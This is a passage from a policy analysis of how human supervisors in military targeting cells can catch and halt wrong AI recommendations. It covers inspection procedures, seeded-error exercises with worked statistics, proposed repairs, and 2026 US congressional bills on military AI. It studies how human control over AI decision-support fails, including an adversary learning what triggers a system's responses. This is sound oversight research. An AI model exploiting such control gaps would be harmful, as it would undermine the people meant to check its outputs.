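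People also bring these fears from earlier jobs. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that employees hold unspoken rules about when it is safe to speak, such as never embarrassing the boss in front of others or never raising a problem without solid data. Employees apply these rules even to bosses who have given them no reason to. A commander who wants to hear doubts may therefore take over a unit that has already learned to keep quiet. Both studies concern civilians. Unlike civilians, soldiers usually can't resign, and their superiors control their evaluations and postings, so the effect may well be stronger in a military unit, but neither study tested that.

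When a reviewer is punished for objecting, the silence of colleagues can do more harm than the loss of that reviewer's own challenges. Suppose ten equally good reviewers share the 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. Together they make 125 challenges and catch 30 errors. Their commander then publicly reprimands one of them for a needless halt. That reviewer stops objecting, and the other nine keep half of their doubts to themselves. The number of errors that get through rises from 20 to about 36. Only three of the additional errors come from the reprimanded reviewer, and the rest come from the nine who were not punished.

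The commander would see almost none of this. Challenges would fall from 125 to 56, and 24% of them would still prove correct. If the reviewers held back their least certain doubts first, that share would rise, and the reprimand would seem to have made them more disciplined.

An employer can produce the same result with a target instead of a reprimand. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and did not decide what it would cover. But a case manager who thought a patient needed another week had to weigh that judgement against the risk to their own job. A military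 targeting cell that scored reviewers on how often they agreed with the software would give them the same reason to approve its recommendations.

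## Testing whether a unit's supervisors can stop an error, and repairing what fails

A unit that has frightened its reviewers into silence can produce the same records as one whose software rarely goes wrong. To tell the two apart, an inspector has to trace a wrong recommendation from the screen to the person who could stop it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control in general as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, any of which can fail. In a targeting cell, different people handle each step, so control can also fail between steps, for instance when an analyst sees an error but doesn't tell the officer who decides.

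### The order of an inspection

The inspector should come from outside the commander's chain of command and start by checking that the post description and operating procedures specify what the supervisor may halt, who can restart it and who writes the supervisor's performance reports. The inspector then asks the supervisors and the commander, separately, to describe these powers from memory, because a supervisor who doesn't know that she can halt a strike is unlikely to do so.

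Next, the inspector watches at least one whole shift, preferably a busy one, and notes how long each check takes, who speaks up, how colleagues react, and whether a reviewer who makes a query falls behind. People are usually more careful when someone is watching, so the inspector should compare the observed times with the system's timestamps from other days.

The third step is to get the unit's log of challenges from the past few months, including those that changed nothing. For each one, the inspector needs the reason, the time it took to get an answer, the name of whoever answered and what later turned out to be true. If the unit keeps no log, it has to start one. Independent analysts should also recheck a random sample of the recommendations that the unit approved.

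The fourth step is an exercise with seeded errors. It comes before the interviews because they would reveal what the inspector is looking for. The exercise also gives interviewees something recent and specific to talk about.

The inspector then interviews junior staff away from their commander. Interviewing all of them, not just volunteers, makes it harder for the commander to work out who complained. It is better to ask when they last kept a doubt to themselves, and whom they would call at three in the morning to stop a strike, than to ask whether they feel able to speak up, since they may say yes just to be polite. In a cell of twenty, even one distinctive remark can identify the speaker, so the inspector should report patterns and leave out quotations.

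Finally, investigators have to compare the later postings and evaluations of people who challenged recommendations with those of similar colleagues who didn't. One unit is too small for this. If 70% of comparable officers win promotion but only 50% of challengers do, investigators would need about 93 officers in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting even a gap that large. Only a whole service could supply that many officers, and it would have to wait years for the promotion boards.

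### Seeding errors in an exercise

Airports already use a version of this test. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A military exercise also has to show what happens after someone notices an error.

The organisers should plant errors only in an exercise, never in a live target list, where one that nobody caught could kill people. One controller needs to know where all the errors are. The commander should not know, because a commander who expects errors will be unusually patient with anyone who objects. The errors should include faults the software is known to produce, such as relying on an old image of a building, and deceptions an enemy might use, like the wagon of phones in Liptak's story. Some should be omissions, in which the software fails to flag something it should.

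Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require certification of military AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard document listing each system's known failure modes. Test organisers could take many of the errors they use from such a list.

Supervisors privately record a judgement of each recommendation before they discuss it, so that the organisers can tell who missed an error and who noticed it but said nothing. Writing the judgement down may make supervisors more attentive, so the organisers should run part of the exercise without the notes and check whether the unit stops a similar share of errors.

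Suppose the supervisors notice 80% of the planted errors and speak up about half of those, and the unit acts on half of their warnings. The unit then stops 20% of the errors. These percentages are invented, because no armed force appears to have published real ones. The table shows how different improvements would change the results for every 100 planted errors.

| Change | Noticed | Voiced | Stopped |
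|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Supervisors notice every error | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Supervisors voice 90% of the errors they notice | 80 | 72 | 36 |
| The unit acts on 90% of the doubts voiced | 80 | 40 | 36 |
| Both of the last two changes | 80 | 72 | 65 |

If the supervisors noticed every error, the unit would stop only five more, because they already notice most of them. That is an increase of 25% at most, whereas the number stopped would double if they voiced every error they noticed or if every objection were followed up. A course on spotting AI errors would therefore be a poor choice for this unit, and a good one for a unit whose supervisors speak freely but notice only a fifth of the errors.

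The calculation assumes that improving one step does not affect the others, which may be wrong. If supervisors start voicing weaker doubts and the commander responds by acting on only 30% of them, the unit stops about 22 errors instead of 36. The organisers should therefore repeat the whole exercise after a reform. They should also count a halt that comes after the simulated launch as a miss, however good the objection was.

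A unit can also get a good result by luck. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would still have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 errors in an exercise. Because that chance is just under the usual 5% cut-off, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of trials closely approximates this limit, except in very small tests.

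| Errors planted, all of them stopped | Highest true miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

In a cell that receives 50 wrong recommendations a day, a 5% miss rate would let two or three through. The limit also assumes independent trials. Showing the same three people 60 versions of one error in an afternoon provides much less information than testing several crews on 60 different errors.

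Imperfect scores are uncertain too. A unit that stops 12 of 60 planted errors has a measured rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 32%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 20% to 36%, the organisers would need to plant about 120 errors before the reform and 120 after it.

The testers also have to hide the errors among correct recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, 60 errors require 1,200 recommendations, a little over a day's work for the cell described earlier, at 1,000 a day. Making half of the recommendations wrong would be quicker, but the crew would soon distrust all of them, and the testers would learn little about an ordinary shift.

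The results apply to the software version the crew used. A subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon aim to put new AI models on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Units on that schedule could receive a new model before anyone had retested them with the last one. After each major update, a short exercise on what changed would be more practical than a full one.

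### Why good figures can mislead

The share of recommendations that supervisors override is the easiest figure to collect, but it means little without the software's error rate. Suppose supervisors in two units each correctly override ten of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 1%. In the first unit, the software made ten errors and the supervisors caught them all. In the second, it made 100 errors and they caught only ten. If analysts recheck 300 approved recommendations from each unit, they should find no errors in the first and about 27 in the second. The inspector therefore needs a sample of approvals as well as the log of challenges.

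A minimum override rate is a poor way to get silent supervisors to speak up. If a headquarters requires supervisors to override 5% of recommendations and only 1% are wrong, at least four in five overrides will be mistaken, even if the supervisors catch every error. In practice, they would probably meet the quota by objecting to unimportant targets that nobody minds postponing. Commanders would get used to these objections and take less notice of real ones.

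Other encouraging signs are ambiguous as well. Commanders who answer every challenge within two minutes may be attentive, or they may be rejecting challenges unread. Juniors who report no fear may trust their commander, or they may distrust the inspector too much to admit fear. Equal promotion rates for challengers and their colleagues are reassuring only if many people challenge, because the success of a few confident, well-regarded officers doesn't show that challenging is safe for everyone else.

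Seeding errors in an exercise is the best single test of whether supervisors can stop one, because the organisers know the right answer. But an exercise has no real enemy, no grieving unit and no minister waiting for results, so a crew that passes might still fail in war, though one that fails the exercise would probably do no better there.

### Choosing a repair

Rondeaux proposes more weight for the supervisor's role, attention to enemy deception, and training in when to override. Each proposal would repair a different part of the process, but she offers no test data for any of them.

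Giving supervisors' doubts more weight should make a unit more likely to act on them, and may encourage supervisors to voice them. Rondeaux warns that oversight becomes "performative" if experienced people hold the post without command authority. The 2010 strike in Uruzgan partly supports her, because the screeners who reported children couldn't stop the drone crew from playing this down. But the commanders who approved the Minab target had ample authority, and they set the warnings aside. Authority seems to help only if the person who holds it is not also under pressure to produce targets. A unit could cheaply test whether authority helps by running two similar exercises, one in which the supervisor may halt a strike and one in which the supervisor can only advise.

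Watching for enemy deception mainly helps supervisors notice errors. That would do little for the unit in the example while its supervisors notice 80% of errors. But a clever deception could halve that figure, and the unit would then stop only ten errors in 100. Rondeaux points out that an enemy can learn what triggers a system's responses by observing it, while the system's own operators may not know. Her example of such a trick is fictional, but exercises with a team playing the enemy would show how serious the danger is for a particular system.

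The evidence for override training is better but indirect. The Patriot inquiries found that drills had taught crews to trust the screen, so different training could plausibly teach them to question it. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but what they were taught may not be the reason. No study described here has followed officers from a course on overriding AI into a unit and counted the errors they stopped.

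Software can make objecting easier. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that a system should have four properties:

- Authorised staff can reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work.
- They can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
- Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go to a higher level of review automatically.
- No output can trigger an attack or another serious action by itself.

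Wei and Shu mainly want to prevent commercial suppliers from controlling what a military can do, and they describe their argument as conceptual, not experimental. Past cases suggest that some of the properties are more useful than others. People approved the targets that Lavender produced and the strike lists that included the school in Minab, so keeping the software from acting by itself did not prevent those errors. Patriot's Weapon Safe mode has the same limit.

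Seeing the data behind an output would probably have helped more at Minab, if reviewers had noticed the image's age and acted on it. Automatic escalation is attractive because it doesn't rely on a junior person to speak up. But it works only when the software flags a case as doubtful, and the most dangerous errors may be the ones it reports with high confidence. Escalation also sends the case to senior officers, who were the ones rushing at Minab.

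The US Army's two-challenge rule lets an aircrew member take over another member's duties, even a superior's, if that person doesn't answer two consecutive challenges. The rule works well when a pilot has become fixated on one problem or has passed out. Airlines teach related habits because of accidents in which a junior pilot saw the danger but only hinted at it. Flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines taught these habits, but aircraft, warning systems and regulation also improved, so it is hard to say how much the habits contributed.

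An analyst can't take the controls from a commander, so the nearest equivalent would be to pause a planned strike automatically if nobody answers a second challenge. In the example, a rule that raised the share of voiced doubts the unit acts on from 50% to 90% would nearly double the number of errors stopped. But a commander can satisfy the rule by replying "Noted, continue." To be useful, it has to require a reply that addresses the doubt, such as the date of a newer image. The pause would also come too late in some emergencies, such as the shootdown by the USS Gettysburg.

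Protected reporting works over a longer period. In American civil aviation, NASA collects reports of mistakes and near misses, removes the names and circulates the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. NASA has no power to punish the people who report, which is probably a large part of why they do it. A military version could reveal that several units had seen the same fault. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Jordan and Kuwait saw the same fault but could not share what they had seen with each other.

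However, a report filed after a strike can't stop it. The number of reports also doesn't show how common errors are, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. American law forbids reprisals against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but an analyst who doubts a photograph may not be alleging wrongdoing. It is also hard to prove that a mediocre performance report was a reprisal. Protection would therefore need to cover ordinary professional doubts, and an office outside the unit should be able to review the performance reports of people who raise them.

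### Speed and mistaken overrides

The usual objection to all these repairs is that they take time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, although it favours stricter rules, sets out the argument that the side that can observe, decide and act first has an advantage, and that a drone that needs a person's approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. Rondeaux adds that training officers to question AI would conflict with military cultures that reward efficiency and compliance.

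In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026), Dan Summers concedes that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He thinks they should redesign it, agree in advance which judgements must remain human, and use the same technology to improve oversight. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or turn a neighbourhood against the force that needs its help, and no fixed rule determines when that harm is too great. If software took over routine tasks, such as checking for a newer image, people would have more time for these questions, though nobody has shown how much time it would save in practice.

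The other reply is to slow down only some decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defensive systems. The exclusion is sensible, but five seconds is a quarter of the time that the Israeli officer B. gave each Lavender target. The minimum would prevent instant approval but would not ensure careful thought, and it would not cover the review of target lists.

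Mistaken overrides are the more serious worry, because a unit's error figures may not show them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reform raises the number of errors stopped from 10 to 18. If it also raises the number of good recommendations halted from 20 to 60, the unit accepts five more needless halts for each additional error it stops. That may be worthwhile for planned strikes on buildings, but not for missile defence.

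The organisers of a seeded-error exercise can measure needless objections by planting some correct recommendations that look strange. Otherwise, a crew could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The organisers should report needless objections, missed errors and the minutes lost, so that commanders can judge the reform on its actual drawbacks.

Rondeaux also raises a technical difficulty: a neural network often can't produce an explanation of why it gave one feature more weight than another. Many useful challenges, such as asking how old a photograph is, don't depend on one. When the only possible doubt is about the network's own reasoning, a check with a different sensor may be the only option.

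### What Congress heard and proposed in 2026

American legislators spent the second half of 2026 negotiating over rules they had mostly drafted by June. Two of the bills come close to addressing supervisors' standing. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would cover both weapons and software that recommends targets. Before the Pentagon could use such a system in operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it met the bill's requirements. These include procedures for trained operators to override or terminate the system's functions, and "the circumstances requiring such actions". That last phrase could help a supervisor a great deal, because if the procedures listed an outdated image as one of those circumstances, a sergeant who halted a strike for that reason would be following instructions, and a commander who overruled the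 sergeant would be departing from them.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is the only one of these proposals to mention challenges directly. Under the bill, testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject or challenge recommendations. This test is optional, while others in the same part of the bill are compulsory, such as whether the system works against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon could therefore comply without testing whether anyone can object. The bill would also require records of what operators did, which an inspector would need, but it leaves ultimate control with the highest-ranking officer in charge of the system, so a junior operator would get no veto.

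Either bill could have an effect without passing by itself, because Congress writes much of its military policy into the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of that bill largely followed a proposal by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would require ways for people to intervene in or terminate a system's action, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. If the Pentagon defined near misses broadly enough to include wrong recommendations that supervisors stopped in time, the repository could become a record of successful challenges. Another section would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential fighting skills, which supervisors need in order to notice errors.

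The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make it unlikely to run hundreds of seeded-error trials.

The House left more to the Pentagon than the Senate did. Its subcommittee draft covered software for "target development" and "engagement recommendation", which would help close the gap that DiNapoli found in the current directive. The draft also called for "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operators to intervene and override. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions as they stood in July. The House version would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for "authorizing,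 supervising, and terminating" the use of force. The Pentagon would then have to name who can stop an attack, though it could name the commander alone. The Senate's rules are much more detailed, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the rules don't directly address the directive's existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the department could still waive its review requirements in urgent cases.

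On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't act on bills, examined the military use of AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, but no serving officer or Pentagon official. This was almost certainly the hearing Oliverio described, where witnesses doubted that human approval is enough. Their warning fits the evidence from Gaza and Minab, but legislators would need to question people who have supervised military AI to learn whether supervisors are afraid to object.

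In October the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). In November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress could address standing directly by asking how many AI-recommended targets supervisors challenged during the war with Iran, and how many of those challenges changed a decision.

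The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. Their announcement doesn't list the AI provisions, so anyone drafting a unit's procedures should check the agreed text before relying on wording from the summer.
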